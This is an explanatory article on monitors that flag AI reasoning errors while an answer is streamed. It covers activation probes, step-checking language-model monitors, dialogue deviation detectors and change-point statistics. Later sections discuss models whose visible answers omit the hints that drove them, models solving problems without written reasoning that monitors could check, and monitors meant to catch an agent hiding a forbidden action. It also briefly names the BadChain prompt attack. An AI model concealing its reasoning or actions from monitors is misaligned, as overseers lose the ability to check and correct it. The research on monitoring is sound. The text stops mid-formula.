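# Flagging AI reasoning errors during a conversation without interrupting the user

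## What it means to flag an error while an AI is answering

Real-time error flagging means checking an AI system's answer while the system is still writing it and marking the parts that look wrong. The program that does the checking, called a monitor, may be a second language model that reads the answer as it is written, or a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activity. Its warning may go to the user, the model or the company that runs the service. The idea borrows from alarms in aircraft and industrial plants and shares their main difficulty, which is warning early enough to prevent damage without going off so often that people ignore the alarm.

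Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to end a lease. The contract requires at least two months' notice, expiring on the last day of a month. The rent is €900 a month, and the tenant plans to hand in the letter on 10 March. The chatbot summarizes the clause correctly, but about halfway through its answer it gives the end date as 30 April. The right date is 31 May, because two months from 10 March is 10 May and the lease then runs to the end of that month. The rest of the answer follows correctly from the wrong date. It calculates the rent due for March and April as €1,800, when the tenant will owe €2,700 for March through May. It also drafts a letter with the wrong end date and advises booking a removal van for late April.

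Someone designing a monitor for this chatbot first has to decide whether it should warn at all. If the monitor estimates only a 60% chance that the date is wrong, the designer has to weigh the risk of a badly dated letter against that of a pointless interruption. The designer also has to decide whether the warning should go to the model or the tenant. The model could receive the objection and redo the date before the tenant sees it, which barely affects the tenant if the second attempt is right. If the tenant has already read the date, a silent correction may only confuse them. A warning shown as soon as the wrong date appears interrupts the tenant's reading, while a warning at the end of the answer may arrive after the tenant has copied the letter. The designer also has to choose between a coloured underline, a note asking the tenant to recheck the date, and stopping the answer entirely,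 which demand very different amounts of attention.

### Tokens, streaming and chains of thought

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Most chatbots stream the answer, showing each token as it comes, so the tenant can be reading about the notice period before the letter exists. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or while they answer. Some services show this text, while others show a summary or nothing. A monitor with access to the stream has to split it into pieces it can check. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits at blank lines, or after 512 tokens if no blank line has come.

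The detection delay is the time between the start of an error and the alarm, which researchers can count in tokens, steps or turns of the conversation. The delay matters because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, including wrong ones, so one error can lead to others. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this effect in the open-weight Qwen3 models, using long answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, which made fewer errors, it was 1.71 times as likely.

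Intervening at an AI's first factual error can prevent later ones. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tested this on 111 erroneous answers from three models by replacing the first wrong fact in each with the correct one and letting the models continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. However, substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well, and when asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right on only 2 of the 111 items. So the benefit came from removing the original claim, and the models could rarely have supplied the correct fact themselves.

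Steps that follow an error can also look sound. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers to mathematics problems from four open-weight models and attributed 89% of them to an early deviation that the rest of the reasoning justified. A monitor that compares each step only with the one before it will pass many of these wrong answers. A faulty step in the visible text also may not be what produced the final answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers cut a chain of thought short, forced an answer, and often got the same one as before, especially from larger models.

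### What counts as a reasoning failure

Wang and colleagues require a chain of reasoning to address the task as the user set it, to take only steps that follow from the problem and the earlier steps, and to reach an answer without looping, digressing or skipping the work. They derive six categories of failure from these requirements and illustrate all six with one school arithmetic problem. Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total, which is 72.

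| Category | What goes wrong | The clip sum |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The model works on a different problem | Reads "half as many" as twice as many, gets 96 for May and 144 in all |
| Logical fallacy | A step does not follow | Reasons that because May's sales halved, the total halves too, and answers 24 |
| Calculation error | The method is right, the working is wrong | Adds 48 and 24 and gets 62 |
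| Reasoning loop | The same steps come round again | Keeps rechecking that half of 48 is 24 and never finishes |
| Goal deviation | The reasoning drifts off the question | Moves on to the history of the paper clip |
| Premature conclusion | An answer appears with no working | States 96 and stops |

Some types of error are hard to tell apart. The tenant's chatbot summarised the clause correctly but then counted wrong, so it made a calculation error. If it had read the clause as requiring one month's notice, the same wrong date would have come from a misinterpretation. A premature conclusion counts as a failure even when it happens to be right, because nothing supports it.

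For a study by Wang and colleagues, three doctoral students marked the first wrong step in each of 2,429 chains of reasoning to find out which failures occur in practice. In ordinary material (predicting the output of code, logic puzzles, arithmetic), logical fallacies and calculation errors were the most common, and misinterpretation also appeared regularly. Loops and drift were rarer there but common when someone was attacking the model. BadChain, an attack that slips corrupted worked examples into the prompt, led to goal deviation in 91.7% of cases. For a chatbot that nobody is attacking, a monitor therefore mainly needs to catch wrong steps that look like progress. These figures can't be used to estimate the error rate in everyday chat, because the researchers kept only those ordinary chains that contained a mistake.

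Wang and colleagues classify factual hallucination, a false claim that a model presents as fact, as a problem with an answer's content, separate from the soundness of its reasoning. The two overlap when an invented fact becomes a premise. If the chatbot had made up a law that lets tenants leave after one month, and then counted correctly from it, the letter would still be wrong. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced such dependencies in research agents, systems that search for material and write reports over many steps. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones came in the first third of the work. A reasoning failure is therefore a step that misreads the task, does not follow from earlier steps, miscalculates, loops or drifts from the goal, or a fabricated claim that later steps use as a premise. An invented detail that no later step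 uses is only a factual error.

### Four outcomes and two responses

Each step that a monitor checks has one of four outcomes. A flagged step is a hit if it is wrong and a false alarm if it is correct. An unflagged step is a miss if it is wrong and a correct silence if it is correct. The monitor's precision is the share of its flags that point to a real error. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of steps that contain an error.

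False alarms can spread much as errors do. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that checks statements in a chain of thought against outside evidence and flags any that fail, along with whatever depends on them. One sample contained the true claim that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. The tool retrieved a similar but different claim as evidence, marked the statement as false, and then flagged 18 steps in a row. The clustering still let a user trace the flags back to one statement and check it.

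The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had already suggested the distinction. Compliance is acting on a warning when it appears, as the tenant does by going back to the contract after seeing a flag on the date. Reliance is treating the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, as the tenant would by posting the letter because nothing was flagged. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for this where AI is concerned, since people also speak of relying on the AI itself.

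Compliance and reliance can each go too far. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) describes over-compliance as accepting every suggestion without confirming it, and over-reliance as no longer watching because no alarm has sounded. Measuring compliance requires comparing what people do with and without the warning, because some would have caught the problem unaided. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* adopts a condition from work on a clinical reminder system: P(A | N, S) > P(A | N, no S). This means that when an action A is necessary (N), people are more likely to take it with the warning system S than without it. By that standard, a flag that the tenant reads and acts on achieves nothing if the tenant would have checked the date anyway.

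Much of the evidence on how people respond to warnings is older than chatbots. It comes from pilots using cockpit automation, control-room operators, hospital staff facing alarms and reminders, and people clicking through browser security warnings. These settings supply distinctions that carry over well. Control-room research, for instance, separates false alarms from nuisance alarms, which *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* describes as annoyances that arise because the system ignores context. A flag on a harmless typo in the tenant's letter would be a nuisance alarm. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, almost all safety-related workplaces set their alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, and most of the resulting alarms are false. The numbers from these settings transfer less easily. Control-room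 operators are trained and have a duty to respond, and their alarms usually track something physical, such as a pressure. The tenant has no such training or duty, and the monitor is judging a sentence.

### Why readers need the help

A monitor is most useful when people can't spot a wrong step by reading. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. People mostly overestimated how likely the models were to be correct. The researchers also compared people's estimates with the model's own confidence, computed from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. They call the difference in accuracy between the two sets of estimates the calibration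 gap.

The discrimination gap, which concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, matters more for a monitor. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers kept only the cases where the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") happened to match the model's confidence.

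The models in that study, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are no longer current, and most of the participants had no expertise in the subjects. The reader's difficulty probably remains, since it comes from judging fluent text on an unfamiliar topic. The idea that a model's own confidence can make up for this difficulty may hold up less well. Chakrabarti found that a model's uncertainty rises at the first fabricated claim and then halves within a token, even as further fabrications follow.

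Users do not often question an AI's answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to something checkable. Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. In the rest they carried on, though some may have checked elsewhere. The answers gave them little to check with. Although 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, only 1.33% contained a web address. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 conversations and found that in 79% of the AI's failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Those answers dated from 2024. When Potts and Sudhof substituted answers from three present-day models, failures were much rarer, but most were still invisible in this sense.

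*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of conversations that visibly ran into trouble. It covers 249,834 chats from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site; Anthropic released early results in August. Friction, defined broadly as anything that slowed the user down, including a vague request, occurred in 49.7% of the chats. The user was the source in 19.4% of these chats and the model in 38.6%. In the remaining 42.0% the two compounded each other, typically when an underspecified request led the model to misread it. Hallucination alone accounted for 8.3% of the friction, or about 4% of all chats. A monitor that checks only for false statements would therefore miss most of what goes wrong, and in many cases the useful intervention would be to ask what the user meant.

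Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the chats with friction. Challenging the model's reasoning led to a productive outcome in 81.5% of cases, and correcting a factual error did so in 76.8%. Rewording the request was less reliable. It made no progress in 19.8% of cases, and in 40.4% of cases where the user reworded after removing an image.

To protect privacy, Claude labelled the chats behind these figures and the researchers saw only totals. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The figures also have a selection problem, because a user who challenges a step has already noticed something wrong with it and may know enough to correct the model. A warning on the date would give the tenant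 the same chance to challenge it, but Shao and colleagues' data cannot show whether people who need a warning would do as well as those who notice the problem themselves.

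## How monitors detect errors during an answer

A monitor can look for errors in a model's internal activity, in the text of its reasoning, or in the course of a conversation. Internal activity changes with every token, so a monitor that reads it can raise an alarm sooner than one that waits for a step of reasoning, which takes a sentence or a paragraph, or for a full turn of conversation. The choice also determines which errors the monitor can find and who can run it, since usually only the company that operates a model has access to its internal activity.

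### Probes on internal activity

As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. They chose entities over whole claims because a probe can score a name as it appears, while a claim is complete only at the end of a sentence.

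The simplest of these probes reads one layer, about 95% of the way up the stack, and computes a score for each token:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state for token i, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. For example, if the hidden state is two numbers, 2 and 1, the weights are 1.5 and −1, and b = −1, the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the score is about 0.73. Most entities span several tokens, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

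The weights come from training on labelled examples. Obeso and colleagues collected about 25,000 answers from five open-weight models, most of them long answers to prompts that asked for as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for evidence on each entity, and they counted an entity as invented unless Claude found support for it. Each label covers a whole entity, but the mistake may be only a few characters, such as the "02" in "born in 2002". Training therefore starts by scoring every token and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each entity, so the probe can react to the wrong digits without also having to react to "born in".

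To check the labels' accuracy, the researchers planted known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages and had Claude label them with the same procedure. Claude found 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. A person who checked 50 of the ordinary labels agreed with 84% of them. The main tests use labels from the same procedure, so the results below are somewhat uncertain. The tests count a probe as wrong when it correctly flags an invented name that Claude missed, and as right when it has learned to repeat Claude's mistakes.

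Obeso and colleagues report their results mainly as AUC (area under the curve), the measure that Steyvers and colleagues applied to readers' confidence. A probe produces only scores, so someone has to choose a threshold at which a warning appears. AUC measures how well the scores separate invented entities from real ones, independently of that choice. Here it is the chance that an invented entity scores higher than a real one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The curve plots the share of invented entities that a warning would catch against the share of real ones it would wrongly mark, for every possible threshold.

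The table shows AUC for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. Semantic entropy, an older method, has the model answer the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how widely they spread. A model that gives five different birth years for the same person is probably guessing. The linear probe is the one in the formula. The last column adds adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe that are trained together with it.

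| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes outperform other methods by the widest margin on long answers, where a warning during the answer is most useful. Simpler measures of the model's uncertainty at each token also did much worse than the probes on long answers, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.71. That fits Chakrabarti's finding that a model's uncertainty drops again almost immediately after its first fabrication.

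A probe with an AUC of 0.90 would still make many errors in use. At a threshold that wrongly marks 10% of real entities, the probe with adapters found 72% of the invented ones in long factual answers, and the linear probe found 65%. If an answer named 100 entities, 10 of them invented, the probe with adapters would catch about seven of the invented ones and wrongly mark nine real ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for deployment, and the same unreliability limited an experiment in which a high score stopped the answer.

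Running a linear probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model already produces the hidden states and the probe adds only one weighted sum per token. Most of the work is in labelling the training answers, which requires web searches for each one. Labels from one model's answers can be used to train a probe for another. A probe for Mistral Small did about as well when trained on labelled answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as when trained on Mistral's own. A probe can also score text written by a different model, though this takes some extra computation because the text must be run through the probe's own model. AUC then usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. Outsiders can therefore check a closed model this way, although the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because small models don't encode the facts needed to detect larger models' mistakes.

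Another drawback of adapters is that they change the model being monitored, which may change what it writes. Penalizing departures from the original model's output during training largely solved this problem for the smaller Llama model. The AUC stayed at 0.89, and GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, preferred the modified model's answers to the original's 52.8% of the time.

The clearest weakness of these probes is with answers in which every name and date is real but the connection between them is false. The tenant's 30 April is a real date, and is wrong only in relation to 10 March and the terms of the contract. The results in mathematics suggest that the probes respond to more than invented names, since the problems contain none. However, the researchers scored each solution only by its highest-scoring token, so the test shows that a probe can often tell a wrong solution from a right one, but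 not whether it can identify the wrong line. On the smaller Llama model, semantic entropy did as well on mathematics as the linear probe. Newer methods try to extract more information from the same internal activity. For example, *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tracks how the choice of a token forms from layer to layer.

### A second model that reads each step

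A monitor that reads the reasoning is better placed to catch the tenant's error because it can compare the date with the clause. The monitor that Wang and colleagues built is an ordinary language model with a long prompt, and it needs no training or access to the first model's internals. The main tests used Gemini 3 Flash. Each time the first model completes a step, the monitor receives the original question, all the earlier steps and the new one. It returns a verdict on whether the new step contains an error, one of the six failure categories, a confidence between 0 and 1, a quotation of the faulty words and a short explanation. If the monitor finds an error, the system halts the first model.

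Two rules in the prompt are meant to prevent false alarms. The monitor must judge only the newest step, so that it does not report the same mistake repeatedly. It must also ignore guesses and questions such as "Maybe X is true", because a model that reasons at length often tries out ideas before rejecting them. Only a statement that the monitored model presents as a conclusion can count as an error.

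Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on 600 chains of reasoning in which human annotators had marked the first bad step. The monitor located that step in 92% of the chains and named the right category of error in 87%. The best competing tool, a model trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions, located the step in 74%. SelfCheck, an older technique in which a model redoes each step and compares the results, located it in 33%, because the second attempt often repeated the original error.

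Much of the monitor's success comes from the list of categories in its prompt. Without the list, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92% to 59%, and GPT-5.5 fell from 90% to 73%. The list made little difference for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which scored 90% with it and 89% without it. Because Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is open-weight, a company could run this kind of monitor on its own hardware with little loss of accuracy.

The 92% is an average that weights all six categories equally, but ordinary errors are less evenly spread. The monitor located 95% of calculation errors but only 77% of logical fallacies. These are the two most common failures in models that nobody is attacking, so the rate for a normal chatbot would probably be somewhat below 92%. Fallacies are hard for every tool in the comparison because a fallacious step can be consistent with everything around it and still not follow. Repeated or missing steps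 are easier to see.

The monitor rarely raised false alarms. It interrupted 2.07% of correct chains from ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions, and 5.75% of those from BIG-Bench Mistake, which contains logic and arithmetic problems. The claim that about 98% of valid reasoning can proceed undisturbed is based on the ProcessBench figure. The tool that came second in locating errors interrupted 3.63% of correct chains from ProcessBench but 41.09% of those from BIG-Bench Mistake, so a low false-alarm rate on one kind of problem does not guarantee a low rate on another.

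The monitor works in parallel with the first model, which does not have to wait for each verdict. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 0.86 times as long with the monitor as without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that stopping faulty answers early saves this time. If so, the figure combines the delay from checking with the time saved by stopping, so it is a poor measure of the delay in an answer that runs to the end. By their reasoning, that delay should be no longer than it takes to check one step.

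The timing of the warning matters more to the user than the total. Unlike a probe, the monitor can't start until a step is complete, and the first model keeps writing while the monitor works. If the service streams its text, the tenant may have read the wrong date and part of the rent calculation before the warning arrives.

Reading every step also takes much more computation than adding up weighted numbers. Each check includes all the earlier steps, so the total reading grows faster than the length of the answer. For 20 steps of 100 tokens each, the monitor has to read 21,000 tokens of reasoning to check 2,000, plus the question and instructions each time. The monitor also needs the raw reasoning, so Wang and colleagues limit their design to self-hosted models and services that reveal the intermediate steps. This excludes services that show only a summary or the final answer.

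### Detectors that follow a conversation turn by turn

Some errors are hard to see in a single answer. For example, an assistant that arranges flat viewings might say a viewing is booked before asking which flat the user wants to see. *DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) calls this procedural hallucination. Each turn may be fluent and plausible, but the assistant skips or repeats required steps, follows the procedure for another task or pursues the wrong goal.

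To create test material, the researchers had two copies of the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B play assistant and user in 24 tasks, including hotel bookings and medical appointments. They then replayed each of 2,134 correct dialogues up to a chosen turn and instructed the assistant to deviate from that point on. Because they chose the turn, they know where each deviation starts and can measure how far an alarm is from it. Thirty volunteers who weren't told the turn in advance checked a sample and placed the start of the deviation within one assistant turn of the intended point in 77% of cases.

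The detectors are simple and use a small encoder rather than a second chatbot. The encoder converts each turn into a list of numbers, and the detector assigns it to the nearest of a set of groups. These groups correspond roughly to moves in a conversation, such as asking for a name or confirming a booking. The detector has learned from correct dialogues how likely each move is given the previous two. In a new conversation, it flags the first turn whose probability p falls below a threshold. Another version calculates each turn's surprise, −log p, and raises an alarm when it rises sharply from one turn to the next.

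These detectors flagged 93 to 95% of the deviating dialogues. On average, their first alarm was 1.9 to 2.2 turns away from the true start of the deviation, or about one exchange between user and assistant. This average includes alarms that came too early, so it only approximates the detection delay. The gap varied with the type of deviation. When the assistant pursued a different goal, the best detector was off by less than one turn. When a competing instruction interfered occasionally, for example by making the assistant confirm every detail, all the detectors were off by about four turns.

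Burdisso and colleagues set the detectors' thresholds so that about 5% of the correct dialogues used in training would trigger a false alarm, but 12 to 16% of previously unseen correct dialogues did. A threshold chosen on past conversations may therefore cause false alarms two or three times as often in new ones, even when the same model produced both.

Large language models did worse at the same task, although they could read each dialogue to the end. Without a description of the correct procedure, five open-weight models misplaced the start of the deviation by 4.5 to 6.5 turns and flagged only 72 to 83% of the deviating dialogues. With the correct procedure in the prompt, they located the start about as well as the simple detectors, but raised false alarms on 17 to 82% of correct dialogues. A record of how conversations normally go seems to help a monitor detect departures from procedure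 more than general reading ability does.

The need for that record is also the main restriction. A letting agency whose assistant handles hundreds of notices could train such a detector, since every conversation should cover the contract, the date and the notice period before the assistant drafts a letter. A general chatbot follows no fixed procedure. Even at the agency, the detector would probably miss the tenant's wrong date, because a turn that gives 30 April as the end of the lease serves the same purpose in the conversation as one that gives 31 May. Burdisso and colleagues also caution that all their dialogues are simulated and that real users may behave differently.

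The false-alarm rates of the three monitors can't be compared directly, because each is measured over a different unit. The probe falsely marks 10% of correct entities, so an answer with 50 correct entities would contain about five false marks. The step monitor's 2 to 6% is per chain of correct reasoning, and the dialogue detectors' 12 to 16% is per conversation. The probe would interrupt a reader far more often than the other two, even though its rate is similar to the dialogue detectors' rate.

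### What a monitor can miss in written reasoning

Monitors that read reasoning do much worse when the material is difficult. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) tested eight monitor models on 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which remains hard for current systems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions in numbered steps, and any mistakes were the models' own. Physicists annotated most of the solutions, two language models debated the errors in all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

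The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. Without a reference answer, the monitors averaged 0.637, and they identified the first false step in only 26% of the faulty solutions. Scores varied widely. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.844, flagging 73% of the faulty solutions and only 4% of the sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97% of the faulty solutions but scored only 0.525, because it flagged nearly everything.

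Wang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a monitor, and it located the first bad step 81% of the time. The two studies used different prompts and different problems. Wang and colleagues used mostly school arithmetic, logic puzzles and similar tasks, where a careful reader can usually see what went wrong. In the physics solutions, when the experts and the debating models both found an error, they chose exactly the same step only 51% of the time. A monitor that works well on notice periods may therefore be of little use on a derivation.

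A monitor checking a live answer also has to judge the reasoning before seeing how it ends. Yeadon and colleagues tested this by showing monitors one step at a time with the rest hidden. Average balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614, and the share of first errors located exactly fell from 26% to 20%. The test changed several things at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing conclusion alone. The monitors had to make a separate decision at every step, so each step was another chance of a false alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about 82% of the sound solutions, while Fable 5, the strongest monitor, flagged only 3%.

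Monitors score much better when they have a trusted answer to compare with. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied the correct final answer and told the monitors that it was correct, average balanced accuracy rose to 0.796. About a third of the improvement came from fewer false alarms on sound solutions, and the rest from catching more of the faulty ones. The monitors caught more errors only in solutions with a wrong final answer, where the mismatch shows that there is an error somewhere without any need to follow the physics. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a false step, they caught no more errors than before. This group is small, and the false step undermined the argument for the answer in only two of the solutions, so the finding is suggestive at best.

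A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the monitors were relying on the reference answer. The researchers gave monitors solutions with wrong answers and told them those answers were known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when monitors had the true reference answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no reference. In 98 of 177 cases where a monitor had earlier found the exact false step unaided, it now passed the solution. Fable 5 was as vulnerable as the weaker models, flagging 19% of these solutions compared with 83% when it had no reference.

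When the researchers instead presented a wrong answer as correct, the share of sound solutions that the monitors flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new false alarms, the monitors located the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning. Such a warning would give a user a spurious reason to doubt a specific step. A live monitor normally has no reference answer, but a designer might supply one from a second model or a stored document. If that answer shares the first model's mistake, the monitor may perform worse than it would without a reference. Even official answers can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer to be incorrect or physically defective in 16 of the 99 exam questions they reviewed.

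All of these tests assume that the important reasoning is in the text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined this with multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. The study collected 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, the hidden reasoning contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. A monitor that sees only the answer would therefore see no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. Young searched for keywords, which can miss a paraphrase. Results also varied widely between models, and the share of cases in which only the hidden reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 20% to 95%.

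Reasoning that a model doesn't write down is a growing problem for monitors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists detecting mistakes as one of the purposes of monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in new models. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

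One of these changes is that models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any working. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written steps that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Working out when a lease ends takes far less time, so a current model could produce the tenant's date with no intermediate steps. A step monitor would then have only the date to check, and would have to redo the calculation from the contract. Under its own categories, Wang and colleagues' monitor would have to flag the date as a premature conclusion even if it were right.

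AISI's main concern is that an AI agent might do something harmful unnoticed, and the same concern has led Anthropic to put more effort into reading models' internal activity. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, which makes it more urgent to inspect its internal activity. Tools that translate this activity into readable text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production. They are meant to detect misaligned behaviour, such as an agent covering up a forbidden action, rather than reasoning errors such as a miscounted notice period. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence even against misaligned behaviour.

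## Setting the threshold between late warnings and false ones

No threshold lets an imperfect monitor catch every error early without raising false alarms, because correct and incorrect text often get similar scores. A monitor that warns after one suspicious token reacts quickly but often interrupts correct text. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but the user reads further into the error, and a short error may end before there is enough evidence to flag it.

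*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with simulated measurements that average 0 up to the 500th and 0.1 after it, with random variation ten times as large as the shift. An alarm that adds up the evidence of a change goes off 60 measurements after the change if its threshold is 2. With a threshold of 1, it would react much sooner, but it would also go off falsely at measurement 112, before the change.

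An early warning can also be unnecessary because the danger passes by itself. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes this problem in car collision warnings, where a hazard may be gone by the time the driver would have reached it. Similarly, a language model can write a wrong date and correct it two sentences later.

### The start of a fabrication as a change point

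Statisticians call the general problem quickest change detection. A stream of observations follows one pattern, switches to another at an unknown moment, and an alarm has to go off soon after the switch but rarely before it. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies this theory to language models. The change point is the first token of a fabricated passage, at position θ, and the monitor raises its alarm at position τ. Two averages then describe how the monitor performs:

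- The mean run length to a false alarm, ARL₀ = E∞[τ], is the average number of supported tokens that pass before the monitor goes off by mistake. The ∞ means that no fabrication ever starts. A mean run length of 100 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% per token.
- The expected detection delay, EDD = E_θ[(τ − θ)⁺], is the average delay in tokens. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero.

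The designer fixes the rate of false alarms and tries to make the warning delay as short as possible. AUC, the usual measure for probes, can hide a long delay because it weights all tokens equally. A monitor can get a good AUC by recognizing the middle of fabricated passages, even if it reacts late to their beginnings.

The theory fits only if fabrication tends to persist. Itkin checked this on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. A fabricated token followed a supported one 0.4% of the time and followed another fabricated one 90.7% of the time. Fabricated passages therefore last 1/(1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens, on average, which is perhaps eight English words, so a monitor has little time to react.

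### Adding up the evidence

The standard alarm rule in this field is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. For each token the monitor computes how much more typical its features are of fabricated text than of supported text, and adds the result to a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), where ℓₜ = ln(p₁(Xₜ)/p₀(Xₜ))

Here Xₜ stands for the features of token t, p₁ is the probability of seeing such features in fabricated text, and p₀ is their probability in supported text. A token whose features are 3.3 times as common in fabricated text as in supported text adds ln 3.3, or about 1.2, to a running total. A token more typical of supported text lowers the total. The total never falls below zero, so a later error doesn't first have to offset a long stretch of supported text. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold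 h.

Suppose the tenant's chatbot starts inventing a law at the fourth token of a sentence. With invented scores, the sum develops like this:

| Token | Text | Evidence ℓ | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supported | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Supported | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Supported | −1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | Fabricated | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Fabricated | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 | Fabricated | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| 7 | Fabricated | 1.4 | 3.2 |

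With h = 3, the alarm goes off at token 7, a delay of three tokens. With h = 2, it goes off at token 5, a delay of one token. With h = 1, it goes off at token 2, before the chatbot has made anything up. A rule that scored each token separately would fail here at any threshold, because the most suspicious of the seven tokens is a supported one. The running total avoids this problem by requiring evidence that persists across tokens.

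### How fast any alarm could be

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that such an alarm can't be arbitrarily fast. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, credits Lorden with the first theory that judges alarms by their delay in the worst case, without assuming anything about when the change is likely to come. In the form that Itkin uses, the bound is:

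EDD ≥ ln(γ)/D

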